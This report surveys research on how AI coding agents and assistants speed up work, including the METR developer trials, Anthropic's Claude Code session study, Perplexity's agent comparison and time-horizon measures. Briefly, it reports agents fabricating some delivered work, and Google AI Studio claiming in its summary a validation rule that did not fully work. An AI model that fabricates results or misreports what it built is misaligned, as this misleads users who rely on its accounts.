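# How AI assistants shorten the time between deciding to do something and doing it

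## The stages between an intention and an action

AI assistants and agents are programs that do some of the work between a person's decision and its result. An assistant answers or drafts on request and leaves the next step to the person, while an agent carries out a chain of steps after one instruction, using tools such as files, a web browser and typed commands. Both usually run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Handing steps to them may let a person get more done, and sooner, an increase called agency amplification. The time saved shortens the intention-to-action interval, which runs from the moment someone decides on a goal to the moment the result takes effect.

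The owner of a bicycle repair shop, for example, might want customers to book online instead of telephoning. Without an agent, the owner decides that a booking site is worth paying for and writes down which repairs customers can book, how long each one takes, and what happens when someone cancels. A freelance developer builds the site. The owner tries it, notices that it accepts bookings for Sundays, when the shop is shut, and asks for a correction. Then the developer connects the site to the shop's web address, and the first customer books a brake repair.

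A chat assistant would shorten parts of this by drafting the description or a confirmation email, but someone would still have to put each text where it belongs. With an agent, the owner may not need the developer. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes browser-based builders such as Lovable, Replit and Bolt.new, which generate a complete web application from a description and run it at a web address. The owner types what the site should do, waits, tries the result, asks for changes and publishes.

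Someone who cannot read code will accept it largely unread, a practice that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named vibe coding in February 2025. The owner still reviews the work by using the site, which will catch the Sunday bookings but may well miss a fault that lets a stranger download the customers' telephone numbers.

### Five stages and their sum

With or without the agent, the owner goes through five stages: decide on the goal, specify the result, produce it, review it and put it into effect. If each letter stands for the time that one stage takes, the whole interval is

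T = D + S + P + R + E

The hours in the table are illustrative, not measured. They are based on the assumptions that each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends and that only production speeds up.

| Stage | In the shop owner's case | Hours without an agent | Hours with production ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide (D) | Settle whether to have a booking site | 2 | 2 |
| Specify (S) | Write down what it must do | 3 | 3 |
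| Produce (P) | Build it | 40 | 4 |
| Review (R) | Try it out and check it | 4 | 4 |
| Put into effect (E) | Open it to customers | 1 | 1 |
| Total (T) | | 50 | 14 |

Production becomes ten times faster, but the interval shrinks only from 50 hours to 14, a gain of about 3.6 times. Review takes four hours in both columns, but its share of the total grows from 8% to 29%. Even if the agent reduced production time to zero, the other stages would still take ten hours, so the gain cannot exceed five times. Economists call a stage that limits a whole process a weak link.

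In real projects, work goes back from review to production, sometimes many times, so each letter has to stand for the total over all rounds. The other four stages also change when P falls sharply. An owner who can have a new version within the hour may specify less carefully and work out what the shop needs by looking at drafts, which lowers S and raises R. The owner may also skip part of the review, which lowers T further, but the sum doesn't count the mistakes a full review would have caught.

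### Time, output and value

Replacing the freelancer with an agent cut elapsed time, the T of the formula, from 50 hours to 14, and saved the owner a week of waiting and a developer's fee. Hands-on time, meaning the hours a person spends on the job, hardly changed. The owner put in about ten hours with the freelancer and puts in the same ten with the agent, plus the time it takes to steer the agent.

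Output per week counts finished items. It can rise even when each item takes as long as before, because one person can set several agents to work at once. For the shop, the value of the finished work depends on whether customers use the booking page.

Research on AI at work uses two ratios. The speed gain is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. The value gain is how much more valuable a person's total work is with AI, and it can be far smaller. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, uses an example to explain why in a note on task substitution. An engineer spends four hours of an eight-hour day on documents and four on code changes, which take an hour each. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't help with documents.

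With AI, the engineer finishes the old day's work, four documents and four code changes, in six hours instead of eight, a speed gain of 33%. But the engineer uses the freed time to write more code and ends the day with four documents and eight code changes. That work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the speed gain on the new tasks is 50%. The gain in value lies between these figures. It is 41% if value equals the square root of the product of documents and code changes, a formula METR chose for the example.

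The differences between these figures grow as AI gets faster. When AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one, the speed gain is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, and the value gain is 124%. People shift towards tasks that have become quicker, including ones they wouldn't have bothered with before, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". An animated tour of the repair shop might be one. The ordering of the three figures assumes that people know how much AI helps them with each task and divide their time accordingly, and METR lists several reasons why it could fail in practice.

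People's own estimates show the same gap. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported speed gain was 3 times, while the reported value gain was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. These are impressions from a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. The gap between the two estimates is probably more trustworthy than either estimate.

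### How software reaches its users

Much of the evidence on agents comes from software, partly because programmers leave a dated record of nearly every step. They keep a project's files in a repository, which preserves the history of all changes. A commit is a set of related changes, such as those needed to block Sunday bookings, that a developer records in the repository with a short description and can reverse later. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a developer submits for review. Colleagues read it, ask for corrections and, once satisfied, merge it into the project's main version. Users may still see nothing new until the team publishes a release, which is a numbered version packaged for them to use.

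Commits therefore belong to production, a pull request opens the review, and a release puts the software into effect. Commit counts measure something close to P, so it would be a mistake to infer T from them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and found that gains shrink steeply between the commit and the release.

Demirer and colleagues sort coding tools into three generations, each of which covers more of the path.

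- **Autocomplete** suggests the next lines as the developer types. GitHub Copilot, released in June 2022, was the first such tool on a language model to spread widely. The developer remains the writer, and only the typing part of production speeds up.
- **Interactive agents** work beside the developer, who describes a task and then watches. The agent edits several files, runs the program's tests and tries again when they fail, while the developer approves or rejects the changes. These tools arrived in early 2025.
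- **Autonomous agents** work alone. The developer assigns a task in writing, the agent does it on a remote machine, and the developer hears back when a pull request is ready. GitHub introduced its version on May 19, 2025.

The boundary between interactive and autonomous agents has blurred because products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, depending on how large a task the developer hands over and how closely they watch. Agents also existed before language models were good enough to make them work well. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists several from 2023, including AutoGPT, that could already write files and revise their own work. At that time, the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made up of real bugs and requests from software projects.

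Demirer and colleagues left out Replit and Lovable because both mainly serve non-developers. Their study therefore covers professionals and hobbyists who know what a pull request is, but not the bicycle shop.

### Why studies disagree

Researchers use two main designs to measure how a tool affects people's work. One is the randomised trial, which assigns people or tasks at random to a group with AI or a group without it. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, so a clear difference in their results is the effect of AI.

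Difference-in-differences compares the change among people who adopted a tool with the change among comparable people who did not adopt it at that time. If adopters went from 10 commits a week to 16 while the others went from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 4 commits a week rather than 6. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

Experiments and observational studies have both become harder to use as AI has spread. Developers who expect a lot from AI are reluctant to enter an experiment that may take it away from them. METR (2026) found this selection effect growing when it repeated an earlier trial. It thought rising expectations were the main cause, though it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants also said they now chose different tasks, ones that suited the agent, so saving time might not produce more value. In observational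 studies, people in the comparison group who have not adopted the tool under study may well be using another one privately. To address this, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

The choice of measure explains a good part of the remaining disagreement. Michels and colleagues compared field experiments in which developers with AI tools finished 26% more tasks a week with a randomised trial in which tasks took 19% longer. They argued that such results are compatible given the differences in method, scope and time span. The tools also differed. The field experiments tested autocomplete and the trial tested agents from early 2025, so neither result measures the effect of the tools developers use now.

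The share of work that AI does is also a poor guide to how much output rises. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, estimated that AI writes 29% of the Python functions (small units of a program) that US developers produce, and that output had risen by 3.6%. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, objected that this does not amount to eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa's own models imply that a researcher's output has more than doubled, though some colleagues at METR dispute this.

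### How many people use coding agents

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. JetBrains sells programming tools, including agents, but it weights its sample to resemble the world's developers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, found lower use in April among a smaller and more mixed group of 1,100 developers and other working people. In that group, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025, and 37% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) also reports that 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on its own, so working interactively was still the norm.

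Surveys differ widely on how many developers use each AI product. JetBrains found that 39% use Claude Code and 21% use GitHub Copilot, while Stack Overflow's 2026 annual survey, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), found 66% and 59%. The surveys very likely asked different questions or reached different people. Our World in Data cautions that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see its survey, and that the site changed its question about AI use in 2026.

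The use of coding agents can also be checked without asking developers, because many agents leave traces in repositories, such as instruction files or a co-author line in a commit. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19% of projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, had such traces in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 22 to 29% of 128,018 projects in February 2026. The follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), found traces in 72 to 76% of projects begun after August 2025. That figure is raised by the many new projects that are themselves tools for AI agents, and lowered by developers' ability to switch the traces off.

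A trace does not show how much of the work an agent did. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida and Hou (2026) examined 2,361 popular repositories that had received pull requests from agents between May and July 2025. The typical repository had received only one or two in that period. Projects have since used agents more heavily. Among the newer projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, 41% had AI assistance in more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 21% of the older ones.

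Agents are also spreading to people who do not program for a living. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported in June 2026 that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. About a fifth were knowledge workers, who mostly wanted reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. By late August the head of Codex was citing 20 million users, according to *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, but that count appears to include ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks.

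## What one instruction to an agent sets in motion

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop opens an agent and types: "Build a page where customers can book repairs. A brake repair takes 30 minutes and a full service takes two hours. We open at nine and close at six." A language model on its own only produces text, so an agent pairs one with an ordinary program, which developers call a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model the owner's message and a list of tools. The model then produces either a reply to the owner or a request to use a tool, such as one that writes text to a file. The scaffold carries out any tool request, adds the result to everything before it, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a reply without a tool request.

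Each tool request is one action. The booking page might take several dozen, in roughly this order:

| Step | What the agent does | What the owner decides | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Opens the shop's existing files, if there are any | Which repairs to offer, how long they take, the opening hours | Which files matter |
| Plan | Lists the parts it needs: a calendar, a form, a store of bookings | Anything the agent asks about, such as cancellations | The programming language, the database, and whatever the owner left out |
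| Write files | Writes the page and the code behind it | Usually nothing | The structure of the code, the wording of the buttons |
| Run | Starts the site on a test machine and makes a trial booking | Usually nothing | What to try |
| See errors | Gets a message that the table for bookings doesn't exist | Usually nothing | What the likely cause is |
| Repair | Creates the table and runs the site again | Usually nothing | Whether to fix the cause or work around it, and when to stop |
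| Deploy | Puts the site on a public web address | Whether to go live, and at which address | The technical settings |

The agent can write, run and repair the code many times while the owner does something else, using error messages to work out what to fix. For example, if the site tries to save a booking in a table that doesn't exist, the program stops and prints the reason.

Sunday bookings produce no such message, because the code is working as written. The owner gave opening hours but no days, so the agent assumed seven days a week. The agent can write its own tests, but it will probably base them on the same assumption.

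### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives an idea of how often people leave such decisions to an agent. The company analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 users of Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and assigned the session to one of nine kinds of work. Writing, fixing and testing code, together with directing other agents, made up 56% of sessions. The rest involved running software, planning, analysing data and writing documents. As a partial check, automatic logs showed changed lines in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code.

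Another classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning, such as choosing the goal, the approach and when the job is finished, and execution, such as choosing the files, code and commands. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The shop's opening hours would be a planning decision made by the owner. The decision about Sundays is among the 30% left to the agent, and the owner may not know there was a decision to make.

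A typical session had about four turns, each starting with a message from the person. One message set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the person kept control of execution, and about 16 when Claude also did most of the planning.

People who knew more about the task got more work out of each message. Claude rated their expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify and who tended to correct whom. The rating is specific to the task and depends little on job title. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and then catch the case the script gets wrong.

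A novice's message typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of that gap seems to come from differences in the work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the model and the month, each step up the expertise scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output.

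Experts also succeeded more often. A session counts as a verified success, Anthropic's strictest measure, if a classifier judges that the person got what they set out to get and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests. By this measure, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28 to 33% of sessions at intermediate level or above. At least partial success was much more common, at 77% of novice sessions and over 90% of the more expert ones. Novices also gave up more easily. When their sessions ran into trouble, 19% failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7% of everyone else's.

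Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because they are more likely to write that they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success. If these results hold up, knowing how a repair shop works may matter more to the owner than knowing how to program.

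The success rates should be read with caution. Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts that the classifiers used to judge success, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic, which sells the product it studied, could not see whether anyone later used the code, and it left out agents running unattended. The split between planning and execution is probably more reliable than the success rates, because it doesn't depend on judging whether the result was good.

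### The same request to an assistant and an agent

Anthropic studied only an agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, sells both an assistant called Search and an agent called Computer. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using the company's own data.

People tend to give an agent different work from what they type into a search box, so the researchers looked for pairs of sessions, one in each product, that the same user had opened with almost the same message. Yang's blog post, also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, describes a sample of 10,000 such pairs with a text similarity above 0.99, where 1 means identical. Search worked for an average of 33 seconds per session, and Computer for 26 minutes.

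This method controls for the user and the wording, but not for the reason for asking. Someone might try Search, find the answer not detailed enough and send the same request to Computer. That could help explain why dissatisfaction was 55% lower per query on Computer. The researchers inferred dissatisfaction from the tone of the user's next message.

Yang and colleagues also estimate that Computer cut the time to complete the matched tasks from 269 minutes to 36, or by 87%, and the cost by 94%. They got the 269 minutes by estimating how long an experienced person would need for each step that Computer had performed beyond searching, not by timing anyone doing the work by hand. This assumes that a person would take the same steps, including any detours. The 36 minutes match the 26 minutes of machine work plus the 10 minutes they assumed for human oversight. If both assumptions are about right,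 hands-on time fell even more than elapsed time, from over four hours to ten minutes.

Perplexity has an interest in a large figure, but the conclusion that the agent saves time doesn't depend on the exact assumptions. On average, oversight could take four hours, 24 times as long as assumed, before the time advantage disappeared. A language model's estimates were close to the main result, while 25 users the researchers interviewed reported working 5 to 300 times faster. Yang advises treating the results as order-of-magnitude estimates and notes that these early users were unusually experienced with AI.

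The saving also depends on the size of the task. Delegating has a fixed cost, F, because the user has to describe the work and check the result however small it is. After that, each step costs a small amount m, compared with h when a person does it. For a task of n steps, the agent is cheaper when

F + mn < hn, or n > F / (h − m)

By Perplexity's figures, using an agent and doing the task by hand break even when the manual steps take about 20 minutes. Changing the shop's phone number on the booking page would take far less, so the owner might as well do it by hand.

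Computer sometimes involves the user during its 26 minutes of work. It paused for input in 38% of sessions, usually to ask permission, but in 17% it asked an open question. An open question could have settled what to do about Sundays.

### Building software without reading it

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how one of its two authors, a primary school teacher in Bucharest, built software for managing school trips. The teacher had no programming experience but was a skilled user of database applications, and wrote a detailed description in Romanian of the schools, classes, trips, payments and menus. The other author, a computer scientist, added four technical requirements, including that a record may only refer to other records that exist. Google AI Studio, a browser-based tool, built the application in about seven minutes, and publishing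 it took three more, but the two authors spent more than 24 hours testing it.

The application had excellent Romanian, a sound database design and plausible sample data. But the headings in one table were shifted by a column, so figures appeared under the wrong titles. A list of pupils who owed money for a trip also included those who had paid. The calendar control blocked birth dates before 2013, as the teacher had asked, but the application accepted any date typed by hand. The authors were able to move one class's trip to the year 1. Google AI Studio had listed the birth-date rule in its closing summary as one of the features it had built.

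The computer scientist also built a version of the application in Microsoft Access, which took about four hours. The tool saved nearly all of that time, but testing its work took six times as long as that entire build. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tool, because the authors give no testing time for the Access version and were looking for faults to write about. A teacher working alone would probably have stopped testing much sooner and found the date problem only when a colleague mistyped a year.

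How much people check AI-written code depends a good deal on their training. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups had similar opinions of the code and its weaknesses but acted on them differently. About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers. Less experienced people were also more likely to prompt again after an error instead of looking for the cause.

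These are self-reports, and the boundaries between the groups are blurry. Of the 96 participants who reported their programming experience twice, four weeks apart, about a quarter changed their answer.

Prompting again can work when there is an error to describe. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, looked for faults that give no such sign. They had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build four web applications: a speaker schedule, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. Each application went through four scripted stages, from a first version to a new feature, a reorganisation and a further change. The researchers wrote down what they expected beforehand and checked the results by hand. They found 23 distinct failures, at least one in every application and every system, and grouped them into five types:

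- The screen showed something unrelated to what the user had done. In all three image galleries, clicking on a thumbnail opened a different picture.
- A later request wiped out an earlier rule. Each speaker could have only one slot, but all three systems dropped that rule after a prompt allowed several speakers to share a slot.
- A feature existed only in appearance. Two task boards invited users to drag cards into an archive, but dragging them there did nothing.
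- A change broke something that had worked. Cards no longer displayed their status after the task board became a whiteboard.
- The application saved data wrongly or not at all. The galleries stored favourites by their position on the page, so reloading could turn a different picture into a favourite.

Lost rules are especially awkward for people who build by making one request after another, because each new request can undo something they have already tested and have no reason to test again. If the shop owner gets Sundays blocked and then asks for a second mechanic's calendar, the owner would be wise to try booking a Sunday again.

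Vir and colleagues also built a checking tool, FlowCheck, for people who can't read code. Users point at parts of the page to specify what a click should change, and the tool examines the code for violations. It caught all 30 faults the researchers planted, while the best AI model they tested found 26. But FlowCheck could fully check only 11 of the original 23 failures, partly because some faults show up only when the application is running.

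### How long a task an agent can finish

A booking page is a small job. METR measures how large a job an agent can manage by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. It times professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs agents on the same ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it then fits a curve to the agents' successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is

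p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = H the chance is one half, so H is the time horizon.

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025. The best models then had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended the measure in November to much longer, more open-ended tasks.

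Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but that models were weaker on work that calls for judgement than on coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

The trend is more certain than any single horizon. Before METR added the new tasks, it had too few long ones to tell strong models apart. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised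 the horizons by 28 to 47%.

Some doublings of an AI's time horizon are also easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

A horizon of 12 hours describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs or how much time is saved by handing the task over. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents delivered work 88 to 97% faster than the average worker, but that the work was lower in quality and some of it was fabricated.

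Failed attempts cancel out much of the time an agent saves. In a hypothetical case, a person would need 12 hours to do a task. An agent attempts it in one hour, and the person spends two more checking the result. If half of the attempts fail and the person then does the task by hand, that adds an average of 6 hours, for a total of 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 hours. This is only about 1.3 times faster than working without the agent. The time saved therefore depends heavily on how reliable the agent is and how long checking takes.

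Retrying a failed task often doesn't help. METR tested GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third, so a second attempt could change the outcome only on the rest.

The people METR times are also new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knows the project would need less time, so an agent would save them less. Everyday work is messier than METR's tasks, and agents do worse on messy tasks.

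In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at an 80% success rate estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside two AI companies. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to convert scores from another benchmark into METR's measure, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but a large gap is plausible.

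METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that measured how much time a better model saves. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and because no group worked without AI, it shows only how much the newer model improved on the older one.

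## How much time agents save in writing software

The earliest experiments on AI and programming speed tested autocomplete, because agents did not yet work well enough to test. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a simple web server, a program that sends pages to browsers, as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot finished in 55.8% less time than those without it.

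The task was well suited to AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model had probably seen many similar servers in its training data, and that the developers could see the automatic tests their program had to pass. In the summer of 2024, Google ran a comparable trial in which 96 of its own developers did one set task. The task took 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, according to *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören* (Thomas, 2026), a German team lead's review of the evidence. Google's researchers warned that their estimate was very uncertain.

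Field experiments are more realistic because people do their normal jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three field experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company gave Copilot to a random subset of their developers. Across 4,867 developers, those using Copilot completed 26% more tasks, counted in pull requests. If their hours and the size of the tasks stayed the same, each task took about 21% less time. Less experienced developers were more likely to use Copilot and gained more from it.

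The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. According to Thomas, only Microsoft's result was clearly larger than its uncertainty. Developers can also raise their pull request count by splitting the same work into more pull requests, a problem that timing a set task avoids.

### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

Becker and colleagues at METR wanted real tasks and a measure that developers couldn't inflate. They recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects. The projects were ten years old on average and had over a million lines of code. The developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

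Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported the time they spent on each task, including corrections after a colleague's review. The trial ran from February to June 2025 and covered 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

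The researchers measured the change in time as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saves time. They estimated S at +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the lower figure corrects for that by using the developers' own forecasts.

On average, a task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts who had read the study design were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%.

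These developers forecast task times fairly well both with and without AI, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged AI's contribution. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. Thomas describes a similar mismatch in a three-week study of 106 developers at a large software company. Access to Copilot changed none of the measured outcomes, but 84% reported positive changes in their daily work.

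Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reading its output and doing nothing visible. Checking and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted less than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they got no use from much of what they waited for and read.

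Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They already knew the code, and they slowed down most on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge the developers had never written down, such as why an odd-looking piece of code has to stay. Inexperience with Cursor was an unlikely cause, since developers who had used it before slowed down about as much.

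The trial is strong evidence that people can misjudge their own speed, but much weaker evidence about programming in general. It studied 16 unusually skilled programmers working on code they knew well, and the researchers say their results are consistent with AI saving a lot of time on new projects or in unfamiliar code. The tools it tested are also out of date, since the time horizons of the best models grew more than tenfold over the following year.

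### Why the repeat probably understates the saving

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results but called them an unreliable signal. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

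Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. But the estimate for returning developers went from a clear slowdown to a likely saving within about a year.

METR thinks the true saving is larger, partly because the developers who expected the most from AI tended to stay out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined also said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

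A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14.8, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds those two tasks from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

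METR believes that this kind of selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. To estimate the effect of selection, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled these high gainers, which gives an overall speed-up of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI, but nobody knows how much AI would have helped on tasks that developers never submitted, and someone who withholds a 20-hour task because AI can do it in two expects a speed-up of far more than 25%.

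The trial also had trouble measuring time, because some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. If they reported the whole period, the trial counted time they had spent on other work.

### What transcripts show, and the effect of parallel agents

Because so many people were unwilling to give up AI, METR tried to estimate the time saved on work already done with it. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. For the time without AI, it had a language model read a compressed version of each transcript and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded.

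Dividing the second figure by the first gave speed gains of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. These gains are in hands-on time. If someone types one message and the agent runs for an hour, only ten minutes count as hands-on time, although the result takes an hour to arrive.

METR treats the figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff became. In the 34 cases METR checked, the language model's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of human estimates, but they tended to be too high. The model often classified a task as a success when the user had left without complaining. The staff also specialise in their work, so they would probably have needed less time than a typical experienced engineer. When METR asked several of them how much faster Claude Code had made their day's tasks, every answer was lower than the model's estimate.

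The person with the highest gain averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at a time, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Gains were also higher on days with more agents at work.

Running agents in parallel could produce such a difference. For example, three tasks might each take two hours by hand, or six hours in total. With an agent, each takes 20 minutes to describe and 40 minutes to run, not counting review. A developer who waits for each agent to finish before describing the next task needs three hours, which is twice as fast as working by hand. Describing the next task while the earlier agents run cuts the total to an hour and 40 minutes, which is 3.6 times as fast as working by hand.

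Each task still takes an hour from description to result, so parallel agents don't help the bicycle shop's owner, who is waiting for a single booking page. For the developer, a task that took two hours by hand still needs 20 minutes of attention however many agents are running, so they can finish at most six times as many tasks as before.

In METR's trials, developers did one task at a time, with or without AI, so the results may leave out some of this gain. But the transcripts can't show that running more agents caused the higher savings, because people who are good at delegating may both run more agents and get more out of each one. The extra tasks may also be less valuable than the ones the person would have done first.

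### Work people do only because it is cheap

Task substitution, the shift towards work that takes less effort with AI, also makes speed gains look larger. METR cites an internal survey at Anthropic in which staff said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. METR also checked eight pull requests with one of its own staff and found that the equivalent of 3.5 wouldn't otherwise have been done. These made up about 47% of the time that the person's tasks would have taken by hand.

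Suppose a month's tasks took 10 hours with AI and would have taken 100 without it, a tenfold speed gain. If 47 of those 100 hours are for work that nobody would have done by hand, AI replaced only 53 hours that the person would have worked. Counting only that work, the gain is 5.3 times. The true gain is somewhere between the two, because the additional work is usually worth something.

Some of the work that agents make possible may be worth a lot. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) surveyed JetBrains employees and collected 44 descriptions of work that had been possible only because of an agent. Of these, 36% involved an unfamiliar language, technology or part of the code, such as fixing a bug in a system the employee knew nothing about. Another 25% involved tasks that employees would have put off or handed to someone else. Only one of the 44 described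 work that would have happened anyway, but more slowly. Time saved is a poor measure for the other 43, because without the agent the employees would have spent no time on the work.

Most people also spend only part of their day on work that AI speeds up. If s is the share of working time spent with AI and g is the speed gain during that time, the gain over the whole day is

overall gain = s × g + (1 − s)

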